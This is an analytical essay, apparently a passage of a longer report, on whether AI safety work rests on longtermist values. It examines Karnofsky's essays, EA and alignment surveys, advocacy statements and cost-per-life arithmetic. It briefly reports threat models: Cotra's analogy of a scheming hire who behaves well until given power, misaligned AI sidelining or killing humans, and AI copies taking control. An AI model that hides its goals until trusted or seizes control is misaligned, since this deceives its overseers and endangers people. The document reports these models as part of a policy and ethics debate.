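Critics often conflate the series' forecast that AI may transform the world soon with its value judgment that this matters mainly because of its effects on the far future. A person can accept either claim and reject the other. For example, someone who expects transformative AI in 2030 may care only about her own children.

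| Part of the series | What it argues | Is the forecast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Essays on AI timelines | Transformative AI will probably come this century | Yes |
| Cotra's guest essay | Developers may train powerful AI without knowing its goals | Yes |
| *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* | We live at an extraordinary moment in the galaxy's history | Yes for how strange the moment is, but not for how much it matters |
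| Essays on digital people | Software could make a utopia or a dystopia possible | No, readers must also care about digital people |
| *How to Make the Best of the Most Important Century?* | Some transitions would be much better than others | Only for the dangers to people now alive |
| *Why Talk About 10,000 Years From Now?* | The long-run future matters more than the next few generations | No, this is the valuation itself |

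The danger in Cotra's essay would frighten even someone who never thought about humanity's future in the galaxy. She compares AI developers to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can judge applicants only by watching what they do, so a schemer who behaves well until he gets the job looks the same as an honest applicant. By the time the child grows up and realises the mistake, the money is probably gone. Karnofsky also warns, in his essay on PASTA, that the technology could lead to bioweapons or robot armies capable of wiping people out.

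In *How to Make the Best of the Most Important Century?*, Karnofsky ranks Ord's long reflection as the best kind of transition and misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals of its own that conflict with people's, as the worst. He explains that such AI might spread through space in pursuit of its goals, and that humans and their values "could be sidelined". He mentions in brackets that it might also drive humans extinct if they got in the way. This passage gives critics better evidence than anything about dates that the fate of the galaxy can overshadow the deaths of living people.

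Karnofsky states how he values the long-run future most directly in *Why Talk About 10,000 Years From Now?* He thinks things matter more when they affect more persons, a word he uses to include animals and possibly AIs. He expects far more persons over the coming billions of years than in the next few generations, so he concludes that the long-run future, "in some sense, 'matters more'", though he adds that it may not matter more for him and his loved ones. This view is plainly longtermist and close to strong longtermism.

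In the first essay, Karnofsky says he isn't sure that settling the galaxy would be a good thing, especially if it stopped other forms of life from ever emerging. He asks readers to take the stakes seriously, not to respond with "excitement or glee". Critics who group his essays with Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" should mention this, since that paper treats every second of delay in settling space as a loss.

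### Extra lives against early deaths

In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, Karnofsky staged an argument between two versions of himself. One of them, Utilitarian Holden, supposes that 10¹⁸ people could live if humanity survives and spreads. He gives this a 1 per cent chance, which makes the expected number 10¹⁶. Cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 100 million would then help an expected 100 million people. By comparison, a very successful donor who focused on today's world might prevent 10,000 early deaths.

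Non-Utilitarian Holden replies that making it likelier that somebody will exist doesn't benefit that person. His opponent asks him to compare three worlds:

- In World A, five billion people have lives that rate 8 out of 10.
- In World B, five billion people have lives that rate 8.1, and another five billion have lives that rate 7.
- In World C, ten billion people have lives that rate 8.

Most people prefer B to A because five billion people are better off and the newcomers have decent lives. They also prefer C to B because the worse-off half gains a lot while the better-off half loses very little. So C seems better than A, although it differs only in having more people.

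Non-Utilitarian Holden can't find the mistake in the argument, but his opponent's view has an ugly result. If extra lives always add value, a world with 10¹⁸ people in horrible suffering could be better than one with 10¹⁸ happy people, as long as the first world also held enough people whose lives were barely worth living. Non-Utilitarian Holden says he feels "tricked" and never agreed to trade today's injustices for a larger future population.

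Karnofsky calls the utilitarian case "compelling, but not wholly convincing". If it were the only case for reducing existential risk, he would spend some of a hypothetical $1 billion on that work, "but probably not the majority". He is convinced that AI deserves attention mostly because he thinks its risks are very large and very neglected, and says they would be worth focusing on even with "much more modest estimates" of how many people they affect. He is less sure that anyone should work on the risks if they were tiny. He says the case in the series "doesn't require unusual views about population ethics", and he finds it more compelling than the utilitarian one.

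Karnofsky's reservations are real, and a critic who presents him as a convinced total utilitarian is wrong. But defenders shouldn't treat them as a rejection of longtermism. Population ethics is about whether it is good to create extra happy people. Much of the series is instead about what life will be like for people who will exist in some form anyway, for example whether a dictator will control them forever. A reader who thinks extra lives have no value can still care about that, but she has to care about people who will live long after everyone she knows is dead, which is the main thing longtermists ask of her.

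Karnofsky went further than this essay in *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, where he said that if digital people are coming, they make up most of those anyone can now help. He compared how he reached this view to how jazz fans start with Louis Armstrong and end up enjoying what sounds like noise to others. He began with malaria nets, moved on to animals in factory farms, and kept asking whether he could help more.

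Karnofsky said some people think that even a 0.1 per cent chance of living in the most important century would justify much of the same work. He wasn't sure it would, and said his team acted on the belief that the chance was really good. That separates him from the caricature of a longtermist who will act on even a tiny chance if the possible benefit is large enough.

In his introduction to the New York Times interview, the host, Klein, explained how giving moral weight to "all the potential human beings in the future" leads people to worry about killer AI, so critics shouldn't attribute that account to Karnofsky. Klein also introduced worldview diversification, the practice of acting on several worldviews at once instead of choosing between them. Karnofsky gave a good example when he said that people might one day regard the treatment of farm animals as "the greatest moral issue of our time".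 Beckstead had rated the same cause lower because it did little to shape the far future.

In 2023, Karnofsky spoke to 80,000 Hours again and argued against what the programme called "hardcore utilitarianism". In the interview, which Wiblin and Harris recorded, he made a case for worrying about AI even if machines never become smarter than people. Developers could copy an AI as capable as the best humans until the copies outnumbered us, and if the copies had different values, people could lose control of the world. He also said that AI would be much less scary without very rapid change, and that he would then be tempted to work on other problems and deal with AI as it came. It would be strange for someone to say this if their concern about AI came only from the size of the distant future.

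### Objections to the series

Gleiberman quotes Karnofsky accurately on "a wacky, sci-fi feel." In the next sentence Karnofsky says that his thesis is very far from where he expected to end up, and he goes on to describe years of trying to find flaws in it. So he was admitting that his forecast sounds strange, and the line isn't about whose lives matter. Karnofsky's essay on the next 10,000 years would have been better evidence of his priorities.

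One critic within effective altruism complained on the movement's forum that Karnofsky never defines importance in a way that would let anyone compare two centuries. Karnofsky offers two meanings. The first is that this is the last century in which humans as we know them can shape what comes after them, and the second is that it is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy. Both describe what might happen this century more than they provide a test that could be applied to other centuries. The critic also thought that the vagueness made the claim more persuasive, since readers could agree with "could be the most important century" while interpreting it differently.

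The same critic objected to how Karnofsky handled the odds. Karnofsky acknowledges that if civilisation will last for billions of years, the starting chance that any given century is the most important is less than one in ten million. He raises it to about one in 1,000 by supposing that people will launch a galactic civilisation in the next 1,000 centuries. His own estimate is still at least 150 times higher than that. To narrow the gap, he points to the speed of economic growth and the recent invention of computers, but a century can be unusual in those ways without being the one in which transformative AI arrives. The criticism is strongest against his suggestion that a claim this large doesn't need especially strong support. It is weaker against the forecast itself, because Cotra's method uses evidence about AI.

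Karnofsky also weakens the claim in his title. In the first essay he says that someone who expects people to settle the galaxy in 100,000 years shares his view "in the scheme of things", because the difference wouldn't fill one pixel on his timeline. That helps to show that our era is extraordinary, but not that this century matters more than the next 999. He says in an appendix that he chose the title largely as a wake-up call, and that he would still think the series broadly right if the title were wrong.

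Another reader took Karnofsky to mean that humanity is in a short period of danger and will be much safer afterwards, and doubted that anyone could forecast trillions of years without new risks. Thorstad's criticism of longtermism centers on the same assumption. Karnofsky's answer is lock-in, the idea that a future society could fix its rulers or values permanently. Dictators have always died, and new generations have changed what they left behind, but digital rulers needn't age and could program a virtual world to reset itself whenever something important changed.

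Karnofsky called his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". The economist Robin Hanson objected on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that competition between societies would keep things changing. Karnofsky replied that the first country with PASTA might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead over its rivals, or that the great powers might divide up the galaxy and leave each other alone. Both are possible, but he remained "far from confident". If lock-in is impossible, it is much harder to say how anything people do now could predictably help someone in a billion years, so the value placed on future people should affect present decisions much less. The forecast about AI would be unaffected, as would the danger to people who are alive when it arrives.

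### What the essays prove about Open Philanthropy's grants

Karnofsky published the essays on his personal blog, but he connected them to grantmaking himself. In the 2021 interview, he said this hypothesis guided how the longtermist team he led used a great deal of money and talent. 80,000 Hours, whose largest donor was Open Philanthropy, also said the series set out part of the worldview behind the team's grants. This is strong evidence of why Karnofsky wanted to fund AI safety in 2021, but it doesn't cover the half of the organisation that Berger ran.

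The essays came after many of the decisions they explain. Karnofsky said the reasoning had existed mainly in informal conversations and shared documents, and that he found it unhealthy to bet so much on arguments that a sceptic couldn't read. Open Philanthropy had already made its case for work on AI in 2016. A critic can use the series to interpret earlier grants, but it may give a tidier account than anyone had in mind at the time.

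For critics of the funding, the most revealing passage is about recruitment. Karnofsky listed spreading ideas and building communities among the actions he considered clearly useful. He wanted more people who took the risk of misaligned AI seriously and looked for the best outcome for the whole world "over the long future", "particularly working for AI labs and governments". Open Philanthropy's document about choosing Horizon fellows, written a year later, has similar language. Karnofsky was open about wanting officials to share his outlook, but the resemblance doesn't prove that Horizon chose longtermists.

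His other suggestions depend much less on the valuation, and someone who cared only about people now alive could support nearly all of them. He recommended technical research on making AI do what people want, studies of the main unanswered questions, and efforts to give governments better values. He also thought it might help to discourage heavy investment in AI and to build trust between the great powers.

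Open Philanthropy's published reasons for particular AI grants are plainer than those in the series. In its write-up of the 2017 grant to OpenAI, it said that it mainly hoped to influence the company's approach to safety and governance. The later grants for the Carnegie Mellon benchmark and for research on controlling AI systems don't depend on the valuation either, though Hadshar's grant does.

A short grant description is weak evidence about motives, however, because a longtermist and a worried parent would describe the same experiment the same way. Grants that only a longtermist valuation of the future can justify, such as work on how a distant civilisation should treat its digital citizens, would be more informative. If critics could show that such grants made up a large share of the AI programme, they would have much stronger evidence than the essays provide that concern for the far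 future determined where the money went.

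## Whether the documents match what AI safety people believe and say

Karnofsky explained at length why he cared about AI, but most people who work on AI safety have never published their reasons. Several organisations have surveyed them, or the effective altruists around them. None of these surveys asked AI safety workers for their main moral reason for doing the job, so readers have to infer it from their answers to other questions.

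### Surveys of effective altruists

The best figures come from the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs. About 3,000 people took it in November and December 2022. Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey* that 46 per cent agreed, and 37 per cent disagreed, that "the most important consideration" for anyone trying to do good is how we affect the very distant future. The answers formed two clusters, one on each side. The statement is close to strong longtermism, yet fewer than half agreed with it, even in the movement that did most to promote that view. Only 27 per cent agreed, and 43 per cent disagreed, with a statement nearer to Bostrom's calculations, that most of the expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings.

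The same survey can support critics who distinguish the core of the movement from its ordinary members. Among highly engaged respondents, 47 per cent gave their top rating only to causes that Rethink Priorities classed as longtermist, such as AI and biosecurity, and 13 per cent only to "neartermist" ones, such as global poverty. Among the less engaged, the figures were 26 and 31 per cent. The highly engaged were also more likely to agree with the statement about the long-term future. But Rethink Priorities based the two labels on a statistical analysis of which causes tend to appeal to the same people, and it has repeatedly warned that someone may favour a "longtermist" cause for reasons other than longtermism.

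Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* analysed about 1,850 responses. Thirty-five per cent of respondents called AI risk a top priority, and 30 per cent said the same of global health and poverty. AI's average rating had risen since 2022, while average agreement with the statement about the long-term future had fallen by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, to roughly neutral. The two surveys' respondents weren't all the same people, but growth in longtermist belief doesn't explain why the movement became more worried about AI.

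Within each survey, though, people who agreed with the statement about the long-term future tended to rate AI higher as a concern, and so did people who thought digital minds would matter most. Neither view correlated much with how people rated biosecurity or nuclear security. If all three concerns came from an ordinary fear of dying, it would be odd for only concern about AI to be higher among people with unusual views about the future. This pattern is probably the best statistical evidence for the critics' view, but it could also arise because people who expect AI to change everything are more likely both to fear it and to think that digital minds will matter.

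One reader asked the survey team why AI would count as a longtermist cause when so many people expect the danger within ten years. The team replied that respondents who rated AI highly gave almost twice as large a share of resources to longtermist causes. That reply is weaker than it sounds, because the survey's option was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so someone who feared dying in an AI catastrophe next year would also have had to choose it.

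The EA Survey misses everyone outside effective altruism, including AI safety workers who never joined or have left.

### Surveys of the people who do the work

AE Studio, a company that works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), ran two surveys in 2024 and published the results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. It recruited about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers, mostly through posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. About 25 per cent of the effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, and about 45 per cent disagreed. About 30 per cent agreed that the shift towards those causes had been positive, and about 35 per cent disagreed. (The post gives 25 per cent for agreement, but its author gave the higher figure in a later comment.)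 The same respondents had predicted that over 40 per cent of the community would agree with each statement, so effective altruists themselves overestimated how longtermist their movement was.

A member of the Rethink Priorities team disputed this reading in the comments. In the EA Survey, AI and biosecurity came first among the more than 500 respondents who worked at effective altruist organisations and the more than 800 who did direct work on a cause. The Rethink researcher suggested that someone might personally put AI first without wanting the whole movement to focus primarily on it. That seems right, and the EA Survey's samples are much larger.

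A more basic limitation for the dispute about motives is that AE Studio published answers about longtermism only for its sample of effective altruists, which excluded anyone doing technical alignment work. About two-thirds of the alignment researchers supported pausing or greatly slowing AI development, but this doesn't show their reasons, since Bostrom's reasoning in "Astronomical Waste" would lead a total utilitarian to slow down too.

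The most recent survey covers people at the top of the field. In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed people who were due to attend, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. The organisers didn't ask them why they cared about these outcomes.

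But some of the comments support what Torres said about the word "extinction". One respondent wouldn't count it as disempowerment if humans as they exist today were gone but humanity's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. Another made an exception for people deliberately handing power to a successor species that shared many of their values. These two people, prominent enough to be at such an event, expressed in their own words an outlook that Torres had to reconstruct from books and old articles. It is not known how many of the other 57 share it. A critic who knew the event also complained that the organisers had chosen guests from one cluster of opinion, which he thought represented perhaps 30 per cent of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

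Interviews could show people's reasons more directly. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 experts in 2024. The interviewers were surprised by how much opposition they found to the standard view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. They asked how things might go wrong and what to do, so the answers explained the experts' forecasts more than their values.

### The case that advocates make in public

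The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had more room to mention future generations than the one-sentence statement of the same year, but the closest it comes to discussing the far future is citing a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought that AI "threatens humanity's future". In the release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, compared AI to COVID-19, which the public hadn't worried about beforehand, and to the atomic bomb. He also called for action on malicious use and misinformation, which he described as immediate risks.

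The Future of Life Institute went further on 22 October 2025, when it launched a call to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in". Early supporters included Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported over 50,000 signatories.

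*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, is dated later than the launch. It lists lost jobs as the first danger, followed by threats to civil liberties, human control and national security, with extinction last. Of the 13 people it quotes, two mention extinction and none mentions future generations. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to AI that will "groom our kids" and make money from advertising. The evangelical leader Walter Kim worries that a reckless race would waste AI's power to relieve suffering. The institute picked these quotations to show the breadth of its coalition, so they aren't a fair sample of its own staff's views. But it is hard to believe that Bostrom's writing led Bannon and a papal adviser to sign.

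Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce. The 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), aims to help policymakers who must act before the evidence on a risk is complete. It covers risks including fraud, cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and effects on jobs. The writing team included two researchers from Forethought, which publishes MacAskill's current work. One of them, Hadshar, had received Open Philanthropy's grant for projects related to longtermism. Sayash Kapoor was also on the writing team, and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. Both are well known for arguing that AI is a normal technology.

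Critics can fairly complain about this edition's narrower scope, though that complaint doesn't concern vast numbers of future people. Bengio and colleagues limited the edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which the previous edition covered. They wanted to complement other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. Someone who already suspected that talk of advanced AI crowds out present harms would see the cut as confirmation.

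Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares put their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title appeals directly to the reader's own survival.

| Text | People now alive | Future generations | Cosmic numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 extinction statement and press release | Yes, through the risk of extinction | Only in the poll about "humanity's future" | No |
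| 2025 superintelligence statement and press release | Yes, through jobs, freedoms, security and survival | Not mentioned | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* 2026, stated aims | Yes, through harms that have begun or may come soon | Not mentioned | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), title | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Future of Life Institute, description of itself | Compatible with its aim of "benefitting life" | Compatible with it too | No |

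The most prominent public appeals don't depend on giving moral weight to trillions of unborn people, so a reader who gives those people no weight can still find the arguments persuasive. However, these appeals are only a few well-known texts and can't represent everything that advocates publish.

Texts for people inside the field are less clear. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, as saying it exists mainly because misaligned AI may pose the greatest risk "to our civilization that has ever arisen". That concern could come from longtermism or from worry about people alive now, such as one's own children. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the field began with philosophers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and effective altruism has heavily influenced it since. But the paper that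 turned their worries into a technical programme listed five engineering problems that anyone who wants software to work properly has a reason to solve, including how to stop a system from causing harmful side effects or exploiting loopholes in its goals.

### What follows if only people now alive count

About 8.3 billion people are alive. If there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill all of them, the expected number of deaths is 83 million. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so it would take about 140 years to kill that many. The expected number is an average, and in 99 cases out of 100 AI would kill nobody.

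A large expected loss doesn't make AI safety the best use of money, because the money might achieve nothing. At about $4,000 per life saved, $1 billion spent on bed nets saves 250,000 people. To do as well, $1 billion of AI safety work must cut the chance of everyone's death by 0.003 percentage points (250,000 ÷ 8.3 billion). How hard that is depends on how big the risk is to begin with:

- If the risk is 10 per cent, the money must remove about one part in 3,300 of it.
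- If it is 1 per cent, the money must remove about one part in 330.
- If it is 0.1 per cent, the money must remove about one part in 33.
- If it is 0.01 per cent, the money must remove nearly a third.

Below 0.003 per cent, even getting rid of the risk completely would save fewer people than the nets.

Bed nets mostly save young children, who might then live another 60 years, while the average person alive today has about 40 years left. Counting years of life saved instead of lives saved would therefore raise each of these requirements by about half.

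A rich government can justify the spending more easily than a donor can. American agencies will typically support a safety rule that costs about $10 million for each life it saves, so $1 billion would need to save only 100 people to meet that standard. If the United States counted only its own 340 million residents and put the risk at 1 per cent, the money would have to reduce that risk by only one part in 34,000. A senator could support this spending without caring about foreigners or people in the far future.

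The far future matters to the comparison when AI safety work falls short of the bar set by bed nets. Suppose someone counts future people equally and asks how many lives must be at stake for $1 billion of AI safety work to do as much good as $1 billion of bed nets. The last column of the table below shows how far into the future she would have to count to reach that number if about 130 million babies continued to be born each year.

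| Risk of extinction | Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | Lives that must be at stake | Years of future births needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 8.3 billion | None |
| 1% | 0.1% | 25 billion | 130 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 250 billion | 1,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.5 trillion | 19,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 2.5 quadrillion | 19 million |

The second row requires concern for people born over the next 130 years, roughly the period people have in mind when they talk about the world they are leaving to their grandchildren and great-grandchildren. The third row covers about as much time as has passed since the Roman Empire. Only the last row needs numbers on the scale Torres objects to, and it uses the pessimistic assumptions that Greaves and MacAskill themselves consider unreasonable.

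Nobody has measured how much risk $1 billion would remove, so a donor can't know which row of the table applies to her. But she can use the table to see who would need longtermism to justify the work. Most of the leaders who answered the 2026 summit survey would not need it. One of them put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent and thought disempowerment more likely. Even if the risk is 5 per cent, the money has to remove only one part in 1,700 of it to be justified without longtermism. Someone who thinks the risk is one in 100,000 and still makes AI safety her top priority must either be counting a very large number of future people or have made a mistake.

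### Work that depends on future generations

Some prominent people in the field still do openly longtermist work. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that preventing catastrophe isn't enough, because a future in which humanity survives might still be far worse than it could be.

To illustrate the point, he supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, such as through extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI, and that if it does, the future will be only 10 per cent as good as the best one people could realistically achieve. Removing all the risk would then add 2 per cent of the best future's value (0.2 × 0.1), while making a surviving future as good as possible would add 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much. Raising the quality of a surviving future from 10 to 12.5 per cent would add as much value as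 removing all the risk.

Someone who cared only about people now alive could hardly accept that trade, because it treats a modest improvement in how well a distant civilisation turns out as equal to removing a one-in-five chance of catastrophe in her own or her children's lifetime. The essays are therefore much better evidence for critics than Beckstead's passage on rich and poor countries. They are recent, and their recommendations depend on caring about the far future.

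The essays also support the defenders' case. MacAskill says that most people already care far more about avoiding near-term catastrophe than about long-term flourishing, for both selfish and moral reasons, which is partly why he considers flourishing neglected. He also accepts that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival. So one of the founders of longtermism thinks ordinary concerns already give people a strong reason to prevent an AI disaster. He also isn't confident that flourishing should come first, mainly because it may be so hard to influence. And some of what he proposes, such as preventing a dictatorship based on advanced AI, would matter a great deal to people now alive.

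His idea has support among the field's leaders. When asked whether work on "better futures" should get more resources, leaders at the 2026 summit gave an average answer of +0.51 on a scale from −2 to +2. They leaned slightly against more resources for work on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI, but 73% wanted more work on the risk that people would use AI to seize power.

Effective altruist organisations have also moved further towards AI. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, now concentrates on helping people make AI go well. The director of its web team argued in a memo that it should still teach the ideas of effective altruism, listed longtermism among the movement's moral innovations, and said that this view helped shape the team's strategy. An Open Philanthropy grant-maker replied that effective altruism was their reason for working on AI safety. That is a rare direct statement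 of motive, though effective altruism doesn't imply longtermism.

One member of the movement has described something close to what critics suspect. He complained that many effective altruists now present themselves simply as people who work on AI safety, and that their organisations work on mundane questions to gain conventional credibility, hoping to use their influence later against existential risk. He criticised an introductory course whose summary reading covered discrimination, copyright and privacy before what he considered the real dangers, and said that what people like him care about is the value of the long-run future.

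This is more damaging than most of the forum posts Gleiberman found, because he describes people playing down the aim that critics of AI safety usually allege. But his main complaint is that the aim is disappearing. He had met people who finished the course and seemed not to know that existential risk was a concern, and he feared that organisations that adopted ordinary goals as a tactic would end up believing in them. If he is right, the field is gaining workers who don't share the founders' priorities, partly because some of the founders' followers decided not to mention those priorities.

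### Whether public texts can reveal a motive

Critics mainly respond that a table of public statements proves nothing about motives, because a longtermist who wanted to persuade a senator would talk about jobs, pandemics and survival too.

The logic is sound, and simple arithmetic shows how little a public article reveals about its author's priorities. Suppose that advocates who secretly care most about the far future mention future generations in 15 per cent of their public articles, and that other advocates do so in 10 per cent. The first group then leaves them out of 85 per cent of its articles and the second out of 90 per cent, so one article that doesn't mention them is only weak evidence about its author. Even ten such articles by the same person would reduce the odds that she is a secret longtermist by slightly less than half.

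If silence about the far future isn't evidence against a longtermist motive, critics can't treat it as evidence for one. Torres's claim that the 2023 statement "conceals a secret" therefore needs evidence from outside the statement, and so far that has come mostly from a few well-known authors.

Choices tell us more about people's motives when concern for people alive today and concern for the far future would lead them to choose differently. A person who cares mainly about people alive today should lose interest if the danger turns out to be 200 years away. She should object to a peaceful replacement of humanity by digital successors. She should also prevent a disaster that would certainly kill 99 per cent of people rather than one with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, if she could prevent only one. A strong longtermist would probably choose differently in all three cases. Nobody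 has asked a representative group of AI safety workers these questions, although a short anonymous survey could include them.

There is also a case for making motives matter less. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses a study by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the field's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions and described a small community that has great influence on policy and relies heavily on trust and reputation. The paper proposes a code of research practice requiring researchers to share their materials and document their work so that outsiders could check it. Politicians could then judge a claim about a dangerous model without having to ask whether longtermism motivated it. The code would help less with forecasts of extinction, which outsiders can't check in the same way.

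### How to draw a fair sample

Researchers could settle part of the dispute by choosing texts according to a rule instead of looking for striking ones. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed research, gives some idea of what they might find. It found a vast amount of work on immediate, practical problems with current AI systems, such as making models harder to fool. Someone who had read only the documents critics quote would not have expected this. But technical papers seldom explain why their authors care about a problem, and a review of journals and conferences leaves out most campaign material and forum posts, so a test of motives would need a different set of texts.

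Such a test might work as follows:

1. Before reading anything, the researchers list the organisations and people they count as AI safety advocates. They then collect everything those advocates published from, say, 2014 to 2026, including forum posts, articles, testimony to legislatures, campaign pages and grant descriptions.
2. They sort the texts by year and by intended audience, and draw the same number at random from each group.
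3. An assistant removes names, dates and other clues. Two coders then separately record the reasons each text gives for preventing an AI disaster: the lives of people now alive, the next few generations, the far future, the welfare of AI systems, or no reason at all.
4. The researchers report how often the coders agreed, and compare the results by year and audience.

A sample of about 120 texts for each audience would usually be enough to detect the difference if 30 per cent of texts for insiders and 15 per cent of texts for the public mentioned the far future. Gleiberman collected many times that number, but she looked for posts about messaging, so her collection can't provide these percentages.

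The two sides should say in advance what they expect, because several patterns are possible.

| How often texts appeal to the far future | Most natural reading |
|---|---|
| Often for insiders and rarely for the public, in every year | Advocates keep the reason largely to themselves, as critics say |
| Often for insiders in early years, rarely for anyone later | The field's reasons changed, or its new members have different ones |
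| Often for both audiences | Longtermism is common, but nobody is hiding it |
| Rarely for either audience, in every year | The famous documents were never typical |

Comparing texts by the same author would be especially useful. If a researcher wrote about trillions of lives on the EA Forum in March and only about pandemics in a newspaper in April, that would be much better evidence of concealment than the same difference between texts by two people. The intended readers would still matter, since people leave things out of newspaper articles for innocent reasons, including length.

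The coders would probably need a separate category for phrases like "humanity's future," which could mean the next 50 years or the next billion. Removing names wouldn't always disguise a famous writer. The researchers would also have to decide whether to count a post with 40 readers the same as a best-selling book, which would measure what advocates write, or to weight texts by readership, which would measure what people hear.

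Even a perfect sample would miss private conversations, and people who know that critics read the forums may have become more careful about what they post. The sample would work best alongside an anonymous survey with an open question. One recent survey of AI researchers in general included a question about what one thing most worried them about AI, and only 3 per cent gave an answer about existential risk. Nobody has asked people who work on AI safety a similar question about their moral reasons, and a few hundred honest answers would be better evidence of their motives than another reading of "Astronomical Waste".
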